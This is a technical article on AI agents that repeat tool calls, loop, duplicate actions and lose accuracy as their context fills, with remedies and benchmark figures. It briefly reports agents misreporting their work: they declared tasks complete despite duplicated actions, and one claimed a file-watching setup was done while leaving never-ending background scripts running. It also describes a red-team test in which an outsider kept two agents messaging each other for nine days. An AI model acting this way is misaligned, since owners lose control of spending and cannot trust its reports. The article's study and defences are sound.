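Some agents repeat a call because the result doesn't make clear that repeating it is pointless. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) is an engineer's account of a data agent at the company Funnel, which assigned users' tasks at random to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 sent the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, and the query worked every time.

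In one case, the tool returned only a 20-row preview, and the agent kept rerunning the query as if the rest of the data might appear. A detector that looks for errors would not have flagged these calls.

GLM-5.2 averaged 19 tool calls per task and Opus 4.8 averaged 11. GLM-5.2 responded more than twice as fast but took 14 percent longer to finish. According to armincat, the harness was more to blame than the model, because it had unclear tools, no protection against repeated calls, and saved instructions that mentioned nonexistent tables. But Opus 4.8 handled most of these problems, so the model clearly mattered too.

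The improved `filter` tool has the same weakness, because it returns at most 20 products and gives the agent no way to request the rest. If a customer wants to see all 60 jackets under $100, the agent might repeat the call to try to get the next 20. Adding a page number parameter would solve this. Otherwise, the result should include a note that the same call will always return the same 20 products.

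An agent that receives an error at least knows that something went wrong, but it may not act on that knowledge. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 6,617 errors from agents working on science problems. The median model changed its action after only 32.9 percent of its errors. About 64 percent of errors were followed by the same action and another failure, so an unchanged retry hardly ever worked.

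Changing the arguments, tool or approach didn't work well either. The median success rate for the next call was 6.6 percent when a model kept the tool but changed the arguments, and 15.3 percent when it switched to a different tool or approach. Many of these models seem to have repeated calls partly because they couldn't find an alternative. A better error message might help them find one, but an instruction not to repeat calls would not.

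In *TIDE*'s analysis of OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, clicks made up about half of the looping actions for most of the agents. An agent may have chosen the right button but missed it, seen that nothing changed and clicked in the same place again.

### What a repeated call costs

Every repeat costs something, even if the agent goes on to solve the task. Suppose the catalogue agent wastes round 10 on a call it has already made, which adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The model reads those tokens again in every round from 11 to 50. In general, if round $k$ adds $s$ tokens, then by round $n$ the model has reread

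$$s\,(n - k) = 2{,}000 \times (50 - 10) = 80{,}000$$

tokens. At the prices for Claude Opus 5.5, that is 32 cents without caching and just under 3 cents with it. The same mistake at round 40 would add only 20,000 tokens of rereading, so early repeats cost more.

Each repeated call also uses up a round. Qwen3-8B had 30 rounds per task, and its looping runs under compaction averaged 6.5 loops, more than a fifth of that limit. Those runs also took 10.5 more actions than runs without a loop and produced about 11,000 more tokens.

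### Do loops make runs fail?

Runs with a loop fail more often, and the gap is largest for the strongest model Chen and colleagues tested. With compaction, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 percent of its looping runs and 12 percent of the others. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85 and 68 percent. But a strong model finishes an easy task in a few calls and has little chance to loop, so it will loop mostly on hard tasks that it was likely to fail anyway.

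One comparison suggests that hard tasks explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues also counted repeated calls that returned something new, which aren't loops and may be useful. With the full history, a loop multiplied the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by 1.62, and a repeat that returned something new multiplied them by 2.00. If wasted calls were the main reason for the failures, repeats that returned something new should have raised the odds less than loops did.

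The number of calls is also a poor guide to success. Shen and colleagues found an overall correlation of only -0.18 between the two, even though GPT-5 made fewer calls than Qwen3-VL-8B (an average of 3.41 per task against 16.55) and solved more tasks (41.3 percent against 23.4 percent). In *MEMTRACK*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same share of redundant calls, but GPT-5 answered 60 percent of the questions correctly and Gemini answered 14 percent.

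Preventing the loops is a better test of whether they cause failure. When the harness blocked repeated calls, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3 to 5.7 percent, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.3 percent. This is consistent with the loops being only a symptom. However, the agent kept proposing the same calls and used almost as many steps as before, so blocking them freed few steps for more useful actions.

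Training the models not to propose such calls had a larger effect in some cases. Success rates rose by about 7 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but by less than 1 point for Qwen3-8B. The larger models may have made better use of the rounds they saved, though the training could also have improved their choices in other ways.

Planning ahead had similarly mixed results. On GrailQA, it cut Gemini-3-Flash's repetition rate from 29.3 to 1.9 percent, and accuracy rose from 69.1 to 84.5 percent. On HotpotQA, it cut GPT-5-mini's repetition rate from 39.5 to 6.3 percent, but accuracy rose only from 59.3 to 60.5 percent.

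## Stopping repeated and endless calls

A builder can stop the catalogue agent from repeating its failed `filter` call in several ways. The table lists them from cheapest to dearest.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on rounds, time and spending | Any run that goes on too long | Short loops |
| A guard against identical calls | Exact repeats | Reworded calls, and the tokens the model spends on writing the repeat |
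| A message that names the repetition | Any pattern the harness can detect | Agents that carry on regardless |
| Planning ahead | Shortsighted retries | Tasks that the agent has to explore first |
| Retraining the model | Repeats the agent would otherwise propose | Calls that the agent now wrongly skips |

### Limits on rounds, time and spending

A limit on rounds takes one line of configuration. The right limit depends on how long successful runs take, so a builder should set it from past traces. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let web-research agents make up to 100 searches per question. Gemini-2.5-Pro made about 14 on average, and a limit of 50 would have been enough for all but 0.8 percent of the questions.

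Later rounds cost more than earlier ones, so a limit on rounds controls spending only loosely. At the cached prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the catalogue agent's input costs about $1 for 50 rounds, $3 for 100 and $10 for 200. A separate spending limit also stops an agent that makes few calls but gets huge results, and a time limit stops a run that is stuck waiting for a tool that never replies.

Runs that reach a call limit have usually gone wrong already. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) allowed Qwen3.5-9B up to 20 calls per question on GAIA, a set of long research tasks that need several tools. The agent used all 20 in 15.6 percent of its runs, and nearly all of those runs ended in a wrong answer. Many runs of this kind were repeating themselves at the end, though some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more calls.

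Stopping at the first sign of trouble is riskier. When Chen and colleagues ended each run as soon as a detector found the agent stuck, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 25.1 to 21.7 percent, apparently because some of the stuck agents would have recovered. A less drastic design reserves the last round for the agent to answer with what it has found and what is still unresolved.

### Endless loops in program code

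A limit only helps if it covers the loop that is running away. The program around an agent often has loops of its own, like this one:

```python
plan = None
while plan is None:
    reply = ask_model(task)
    plan = parse(reply)      # None if the reply is malformed
```

If the model keeps writing malformed replies, the program keeps calling it. A limit of 20 rounds inside `ask_model` wouldn't help, because each pass through the outer loop restarts the count. Replacing the `while` line with `for attempt in range(3)` and leaving the loop once a plan parses would fix this by limiting the program to three attempts.

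Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program called IAL-Scan that looks for such loops without running the code. It works in five steps:

1. It translates the source code into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, growing data and limits. It covers eight agent frameworks (libraries for building agents), where a loop may exist only as a link between two steps in a workflow.
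2. It builds a graph of which parts of the program can lead to which. Then it looks for groups of parts that can all reach one another, because a program can go round such a group again and again.
3. It keeps the groups that an agent can reach and that contain a costly call or data that grows on each pass.
4. It works out what decides whether the loop continues, and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.
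5. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out likely false alarms.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python repositories. The first four steps produced 340 suspicious loops, and the filter reduced these to 74. The researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 faults in 47 repositories, 0.7 percent of those scanned. The most common faults were missing limits on retries (17), tool-call loops (16) and turns in conversations between agents (14).

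"Confirmed" means that the researchers found no effective limit in the code. They didn't watch these programs run forever, and most of the loops probably end normally when the model gives a usable reply. The real number of faults is higher than 68, because the researchers found seven more by checking alerts from two simpler methods. The filter's output also varies, so three runs of the same analysis found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults.

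Static analysis, which reads code without running it, can't show whether an agent is making progress. IAL-Scan would pass a catalogue agent with a firm limit of 50 rounds even if the agent wasted 49 of them. It also has trouble with stopping rules that depend on an outside service or on the meaning of a text. In the six false alarms, it missed limits that were hard to find, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

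### Costs that outsiders can run up

Anyone who can give an agent text to read can influence how long it works, and the owner pays for that work. According to Hou and colleagues, an ordinary request, document or web address could be enough to keep a loop running if it has no limit.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had their own email and chat accounts. One researcher, who didn't own the agents, asked two of them to keep replying to each other, without setting an end point. The exchange went on for at least nine days, though it used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly what the catalogue agent reads in its first seven rounds. In a separate test, one of the same two agents was asked to keep watching a file. It started two background scripts that would never stop and reported that the setup was complete. In a third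 test, about ten emails with large attachments disabled an agent's mail server.

A limit on rounds per request would probably not have stopped any of the three. Each chat reply was a short run of its own, the scripts ran outside the agent's loop, and the emails used up storage rather than rounds. An owner therefore also needs a daily budget for each user, a cap on messages between agents, storage limits, and an expiry time for every background job.

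### Refusing a repeated call

A duplicate guard stores the result of each call and steps in when the agent sends the same call again:

```
function guarded_call(name, arguments):
    if name can change data:
        changes = changes + 1        # older results may be out of date
        return run(name, arguments)
    if name is a polling tool:
        return run(name, arguments)

    key = (name, standard form of arguments)
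    old = store[key]
    if old exists and old.changes == changes
                  and age of old < max_age[name]:
        if old.result is still in the context:
            return "Not run: same call as round " + old.round
        return old.result

    result = run(name, arguments)
    if result is not a temporary error:
        store[key] = (result, round, time, changes)
    return result
```

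The guard lets polling tools through, but they need their own limit, such as a minimum pause between checks. The `changes` counter makes the guard rerun a lookup after the agent has changed something. Other people can change data too, so `max_age` might be a minute for stock levels and a whole run for a jacket's weight.

If the earlier result is still in the context, a short note is enough of a response to a repeated call. Returning the result in full could add thousands of tokens to the context, since the catalogue agent's first successful search came to 12,000. If the harness has dropped the result, the repeated call should return it again.

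Without these exceptions, the guard would also refuse repeated calls that return something new, which made up 30 percent of repeated calls when Qwen3-8B worked from a summarized history. Extending the guard to near-duplicates, such as calls with a slightly changed argument, looks like a bad idea, because Chen and colleagues found that runs with near-duplicates failed less often than runs without them.

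Qwen3-8B's loop rate of 5.7 percent with the guard excludes refused calls. If those count as loops, the rate fell only from 57.3 to 46.7 percent, because the agent kept trying to repeat earlier calls. It did so in 71.3 percent of tasks with the guard and 69.8 percent without it. Tokens per task rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900, because the model still had to write each refused call. The guard is therefore most useful when tools are slow or charge by the call.

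### Actions that must not run twice

The guard above lets through every call that changes data, because a repeat may be intentional, as when a customer wants two identical jackets. But an accidental repeat could charge the customer twice.

Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026), by an engineer who builds agents at Amazon Advertising, describes how a call usually comes to run twice. A tool makes a change, but its reply arrives too late, so the harness records a failure and calls the tool again, which repeats the change. Neither the model nor the prompt causes the repeat.

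The standard protection is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. The service looks up the key before acting and returns the stored result if there is one. Otherwise it claims the key, so that a duplicate request arriving at the same moment has to wait, and then runs the action. Foojay's key combines the step in the agent's plan, the tool, the arguments and an identifier for that run of the step. All retries share the key, but a second intended purchase gets a new one.

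Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated billing, email and similar services with deliberate connection faults. The table shows how often four of the models caused a duplicate when only a few actions accepted keys and when all did.

| What went wrong | Keys on a few actions | Keys on every action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action ran, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
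| The request was still on its way when the reply timed out | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The strongest models almost never duplicated an action after a lost reply, because they checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. Checking doesn't help while the request is still on its way, because the service looks the same as it would if the request had been lost. Retrying will duplicate the action if the original request is still on its way, but if that request was lost, the action won't happen unless the agent retries.

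Waiting longer before checking works if the builder knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to the right outcome in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait did so in only 84 percent.

Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout without telling the model. These retries cut the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72 to 50 percent. A builder should turn them off for any action that doesn't accept a key. Users can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, because it declared the task complete in 90 percent of the runs that had one.

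### Telling the agent that it is repeating itself

A harness can also let the agent decide whether to repeat a call and add a message such as "You have already made this call, and it returned nothing." Chen and colleagues tried several measures of this kind with Qwen3-8B, and none had much effect.

| Measure | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
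| A reminder when the agent is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| A self-critique when the agent is stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |

The number of steps hardly fell. It is a better test of these messages than the loop rate, which is unfair because the messages arrive only after the agent has begun to repeat itself. Larger models may respond better. A message may also work better if it suggests what to do next, for example by listing the fields that `filter` accepts.

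Telling an agent how many calls it has left can improve its accuracy without reducing the number of calls it makes. Liu and colleagues added a running count of the remaining calls after every tool result. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro got 12.8 percent right with the count and a limit of 10 calls per tool. Without the count, it needed a limit of 100 to reach 12.6 percent, and each question cost 46 percent more. When the limit was 10 in both cases, the agent searched slightly more often with the count than without it, and its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher.

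Ye and colleagues stated a budget in the prompt but gave no running count. The budget didn't reduce Qwen3.5-9B's calls, which went from 8.3 to 8.5 per question, and its success rate fell from 40.2 to 35.4 percent. Because the model was also smaller and the tasks were different, it isn't clear whether the missing count explains the result.

Having the agent plan ahead takes more work because the builder has to change the agent's loop. Planning sharply reduced repeated calls in the tests by Otani and colleagues, though it suits tasks where the agent can foresee most of the steps. Liu and colleagues use a compromise for research tasks. Their agent revises a checklist as it works and keeps failed steps on the list so that it doesn't try them again.

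### Training an agent on its own loops

Retraining is the most expensive remedy and requires access to the model's weights, but Chen and colleagues propose a method, DeLoop, that needs no human labels. It finds loops in the agent's own runs and pairs each looping call with the first later call that breaks the loop.

The catalogue run supplies one such pair. The agent repeated `filter("weight", "<", "500")` in round 4, then called `filter("category", "=", "jackets")` in round 5. The training example consists of the context $x$ before round 4, the looping call $y^-$ and the better call $y^+$. Failed runs can also supply pairs, and 83 percent of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from them.

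The training uses direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\beta$ is 0.05, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better call gains probability relative to the looping one.

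In one training run, the average log-probability of the looping call fell from -40.6 to -132.6. That of the better call also fell, but only from -44.0 to -51.1. The expression in brackets therefore went from 0 to

$$0.05 \times (-7.1 + 92.0) \approx 4.2$$

which takes the loss from 0.69 to about 0.01. The model had mainly learnt to avoid the looping call. It hadn't become more likely to make the call that followed in the original run.

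The next table compares DeLoop with other methods. All rows but the first use Qwen3-8B with a summarized history.

| Method | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history, no training | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 | 24,300 |
| Summaries, no training | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Duplicate guard (refused calls count) | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
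| Imitating successful runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 | 25,200 |
| Loop pairs chosen with the help of task results | 22.3% | 25.7% | 8.1 | 11,300 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each loop | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 | 13,400 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 | 12,700 |
| DeLoop-Mix, with pairs from other kinds of task | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 | 9,600 |

Both calls in each pair help reduce looping. The model still looped in 37.7 percent of runs when it only imitated the better calls, and in 41.9 percent when a random call from the same history replaced the better one.

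DeLoop cut the number of steps by two-thirds, which in itself gives the agent fewer chances to loop. With a higher learning rate, the agent answered almost at once, taking only 1.6 steps per task. Its loop rate fell to 0.7 percent, but it solved just 19.3 percent of tasks. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the agent gave a final answer in 24.0 percent of cases with DeLoop, up from 3.6 percent.

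Shorter runs don't explain the whole effect. Among steps six to ten, the share that were loops fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent. The early answers weren't worse either. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent finished within four steps on average, it solved 30.1 percent, the same share the original agent solved in 13 steps.

### Did the loops cause the failures?

Training removed about nine in ten of Qwen3-8B's looping runs, but its success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. The model seems to have looped on tasks it couldn't solve anyway.

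Larger models gained more. Qwen3-14B went from 45.1 to 52.3 percent and Qwen3-32B from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Summarizing the history had lowered each model's score by about 9 points, and DeLoop recovered about 7 of them. The saved steps may not explain all of that gain, because DeLoop also raised Qwen3-32B's score by 5 points with its full history, where the model had looped in only a quarter of its runs.

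In two other environments, fewer loops came with slightly lower success. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, DeLoop-Mix cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 73.7 to 40.9 percent, but the success rate fell from 7.0 to 5.8 percent. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, the loop rate fell from 96.5 to 83.5 percent and the success rate from 3.5 to 1.5 percent. Both success rates were very low to begin with, so the model clearly had bigger problems than repetition. Removing loops reliably saves steps, but it raises success only if the agent can use those steps to make progress on the task.

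### Charging the agent for each call

Agents also make unnecessary calls that are not exact repeats. Ye and colleagues used a model to review 221 GAIA runs by two Qwen3.5 models, and it labeled 68 percent of the calls as ones that could have been deleted or merged with another. Ordinary training does little to prevent such calls because it rewards only the final answer. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) found that tool calls increased substantially during training.

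Subtracting from the reward for every call discourages repeated calls, but the agent may also learn to skip calls it needs. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. Ye and colleagues saw this with OTC-PO, a method that scores each run against the shortest successful one in its group. After 300 training steps, a 27-billion-parameter model averaged only 0.01 calls per run.

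Several methods try to charge only for waste:

- *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest calls that led to a good answer and penalizes only those beyond that number.
- *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a small model judge whether each call was necessary. The judge sees the question and the call but not the earlier calls, so it can't tell that a useful search is running for the tenth time.
- The knowledge-boundary method has the agent try each question with and without tools. It then reinforces answers without tools where those are right, and the shortest successful runs where the agent needs tools.

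CARE-PO, the method of Ye and colleagues, estimates in advance how many calls a task needs and keeps that estimate fixed. For a correct answer, the reward is

$$R = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big), \qquad u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + m$$

where $B$ is the estimate, $m$ is the share of the required evidence that the agent never found, and $\gamma$ sets the price of a call. Repeated calls appear twice in the sum, so they cost double.

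Suppose $B$ is 5 and $\gamma$ is 1. An agent that finds all the evidence in eight calls, two of them repeats, has $u = 2$ and earns 0.62. Without the two repeats it would earn 0.90, and with only three calls it would earn 1.19. A lucky guess with no calls earns 1.00, so guessing never earns more than an economical search. Wrong answers earn partial credit for evidence, but always less than any correct answer.

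A tag in the prompt lets the user choose between low and high effort. On GAIA, the 27-billion-parameter model at low effort cut its calls from 10.7 to 5.2 per question, while its success rate rose from 51.3 to 57.4 percent. The 9-billion-parameter model at low effort cut its calls from 8.3 to 3.4 with almost no change in success.

The danger of making too few calls was clearer on simpler questions. On 2Wiki, where most questions need only two facts, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 75.8 percent to 63.2 percent at low effort and 70.4 percent at high effort. Even on GAIA, the judging model rated about a fifth of the calls that the low-effort agent dropped as necessary. Builders who train an agent to make fewer calls should therefore also test it on short tasks, where there is little waste to remove and each missing call is more likely to matter.

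## How accumulated tool results degrade an agent's work

An agent that never repeats a call still fills up its context, and its work tends to get worse as old tool results pile up. Developers often call this kind of decline "context rot", but the term covers several problems with different causes:

- The context window fills up, so the run ends or the harness has to drop something.
- The facts that matter become harder to find among those that don't.
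- The agent's own earlier mistakes stay in the context and make new ones more likely.
- Each round costs more and takes longer.

A larger window postpones the first problem but does nothing for the other three.

### When the window fills

The catalogue agent's context grows by 2,000 tokens a round, so a 200,000-token window has no room for round 100. Some harnesses then stop with an error, while others drop the oldest text and continue.

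Dropping old text from an agent's context can make a run longer. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents tasks that required reading about 128,000 tokens of tool results, and their harness dropped the oldest text whenever the context window overflowed. GPT-5.2, with a 400,000-token window, used an average of 141,000 tokens per run, while Claude Opus 4.5, with a 200,000-token window, used 433,000, probably because it had to call tools again to recover results that the harness had dropped.

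Context overflow is rarer in short conversations. In the customer-service tests by Saeidi and colleagues, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode never exceeded its context window as a plain ReAct agent. When helper agents added advice to its context, it exceeded the window in 20 of 575 runs on the shop tasks with one set of helpers and in 23 with another.

### Finding the fact that matters

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), an early study of how models use long contexts, gave models a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The models did best when that passage came first or last, and worst when it was in the middle.

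Position seems to matter less to later models, at least in simple searches. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking a question about it. Moving the sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference, but making the text longer did. All the models got worse as the irrelevant text grew, even though the question and the hidden sentence stayed the same. They got worse faster when the question resembled the sentence less closely. (Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts cause trouble, but it published the code for its tests.)

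Adding a single misleading sentence to the text lowered accuracy further. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week, and the researchers added a sentence about a college professor who advised writing every day. Adding four such sentences did more harm than adding one, and the harm grew with the length of the text. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

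Chroma also asked models 306 questions about long chat histories, giving them either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. Letting the models reason before answering improved their results with both versions, but they still did better with the short one.

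Part of the explanation may lie in attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. The model gives each earlier token $i$ a score $s_i$ for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 and all the others score 0. The relevant token gets 96 percent of the attention weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 18 percent among 100,000. Adding ten misleading near-matches that score 9 to the shorter text would cut its share to 21 percent, almost as large a drop as adding 99,000 irrelevant tokens would cause.

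Real models perform many such operations at once and can learn to score relevant tokens higher, so this is only a sketch. It also doesn't explain why all 18 models in Chroma's tests did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which changed neither its length nor its words, and Chroma doesn't know why either.

The catalogue agent has both problems. Its context is long, and the product sheets are near-matches for the stock list because they describe the same jackets.

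### The same task in a larger environment

In Chroma's tests, models mostly had to find a fact in a text they were given. An agent has to decide what to look up, and its context grows as it works. LOCA-bench tests this by enlarging the agent's environment while keeping the instructions the same.

Zeng and colleagues adapted 15 tasks from the Tool Decathlon and built local imitations of services such as email, a calendar and an online shop. In one task, the agent has to collect every final exam from a course website and from emails, then list them in a spreadsheet. A program can generate this task with few or many courses, and can add exemptions and irrelevant announcements. The researchers measured the size of an environment by running scripted calls that fetched everything the agent would need to read and counting the tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each size, and a program checked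 the final state of the environment.

| | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

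Every model did far worse in the largest environment than in the smallest. Text dropped from the context window could explain part of the fall for Claude and DeepSeek at the largest sizes, but not the fall for Gemini 3 Flash, whose context window was about four times the size of the largest environment.

In the failed runs, agents made several kinds of mistake. One had to find every product that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products, but it fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. A third changed the column names in a file despite instructions not to.

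Stopping early seems to be common. As the environments grew beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls barely increased for most models. Gemini 3 Flash's runs at the 128K size averaged only 101,000 tokens in total, so it probably left part of the environment unread. An agent that stops early would have a shorter context than a more careful one and still do worse.

LOCA-bench doesn't isolate the effect of length as cleanly as Chroma's tests do, because a larger environment also means more work. An agent that has to copy 100 exams has more chances to slip than one that has to copy six. Suppose Claude's chance of getting through each 8,000 tokens of material stayed at 96 percent. In an environment 16 times as large, its chance of finishing without a mistake would be

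$$0.96^{16} \approx 52\%$$

Claude actually scored 34.0 percent. On this assumption, the extra work accounts for about 44 of the 62 points that Claude lost, and a real decline accounts for the other 18. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 predicts less than 1 percent, far below its actual 38.7 percent, so errors don't always multiply this way. We can't tell from the table alone how much worse the models became at each step.

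Newer results with LOCA-bench are hard to compare with these. In *Folio*, Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 75 of the benchmark's tasks, with 15 tasks in each session. It solved between 49 and 66 of them, depending on the harness. Because the harness alone made a difference of 17 tasks, it is hard to tell how much the models themselves have improved. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

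### Misread results in customer service

Customer-service agents make some of the same mistakes as the agents in LOCA-bench. Saeidi and colleagues sorted the failures of four Qwen models into four categories, one of which was failing to extract the right facts from a complex tool output. Agents that fail this way miscount items, use the wrong price or order number, assign one order's details to another, or overlook a fact that should have changed their next action. The catalogue agent's answer about the Tern is an example of the last of these mistakes.

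However, the model that sorted the failures attributed more of them to broken company rules and misunderstood requests. Saeidi and colleagues suggest that agents forget the rules at the start of the context as a conversation grows. They didn't test this by varying conversation length, and weak models may break rules in short conversations too. Misread results were a bigger problem in the runs Barke and colleagues studied.

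Reminding the agent of recent user messages helped. Six messages worked best for the online shop tasks and two for the airline tasks.

### Earlier mistakes in the context

A long run can fail even if the agent is equally accurate at every step, because small chances of error add up. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of having made no mistakes falls to one half after about 69 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed that accuracy can also fall along the way. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It needed no planning and no outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.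 The accuracy of individual turns also declined. (A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if the previous total was already wrong.)

To find out why accuracy declined, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline had to come from the length of the context. Adding errors barely changed that length, so any further decline had to come from the errors.

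With an error-free history, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. But even the very large models got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This may be because models are trained to predict text, and a series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

Reasoning removed the effect in this test. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns. The models could recompute the total from the list of words, but most agents can't ignore their history so easily because they have to rely on what they found in earlier rounds.

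Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 33 percent in a simulated web shop and 48 percent on simulated household tasks. These figures are weak evidence because the team searched for descriptions of agents that kept repeating a mistake, and such repetition can have other causes.

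The result seems to conflict with the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B became much less likely to repeat a call when the context showed that it had already made it. Feedback may explain the difference, because the context in the loop experiments included what the earlier call had returned, while the model in the addition task had no indication that its total was wrong. If so, the most dangerous mistakes to leave in a context are those that produce no error, such as a misread stock level.

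A run in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), where agents manage a simulated vending machine business, fits this explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini described a tool call in plain text instead of making it in the required format. The harness replied only with a general instruction to continue by using its tools. The model kept describing calls for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. By then, its context must have been full of examples of the mistake.

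*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes a similar problem at a larger scale in an agent that played a Pokémon game. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Those actions weren't necessarily mistakes when the agent first took them. Gemini 2.5 Pro can accept more than a million tokens, so the window was far from full. The model also reasons before it acts, so reasoning evidently doesn't always prevent this repetition. The report calls the observation anecdotal and gives no counts.

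### Cost and delay

Accumulated tool results raise cost and delay even if the agent's work stays just as good. The model has to process its context before it writes anything. Caching avoids repeating much of this processing, but each new token still draws on everything before it.

*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of long contexts using 4,708 questions about books. GLM-5.3, an open model with a window of a million tokens, either received the whole book or searched it as an agent, with a harness that replaced older work with the agent's notes. The model averaged 167,000 tokens per question and cost $1,270 in total when given the whole book, compared with 47,000 tokens and $448 as an agent. At the study's server price of $64 per hour, those totals correspond to about 20 hours and 7 hours of computing.

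A smaller context doesn't guarantee a lower bill. With GPT-5.5, the agent cost slightly more than reading the whole book.

### When a long context does no harm

GLM-5.3 answered 74.3 percent of the questions correctly with the whole book in its context, the more expensive method, and 69.3 percent as an agent. The gap was much larger on one set of questions that required combining several facts, where it scored 75.8 percent with the whole book and 43.4 percent as an agent.

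GPT-5.5 scored 56.7 percent with the whole book and 13.1 percent as an agent. The gap mainly shows the effect of discarding text. GPT-5.5 wrote no notes, so it had no record of its findings once the harness removed its earlier work. Similarly, Qwen3-8B did better with its full history than with summaries in the study by Chen and colleagues. In all these cases, the shorter context had lost something the model needed. In Chroma's tests, the researchers knew which 300 tokens mattered and kept them all, but a harness usually has to select text without that information.

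*Vending-Bench* is often cited as evidence that long contexts aren't to blame for breakdowns. Each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and has to order, stock and price its products. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the context holds only the latest 30,000. For nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the day sales stopped with the day the context reached that limit, and found a linear correlation of only 0.167.

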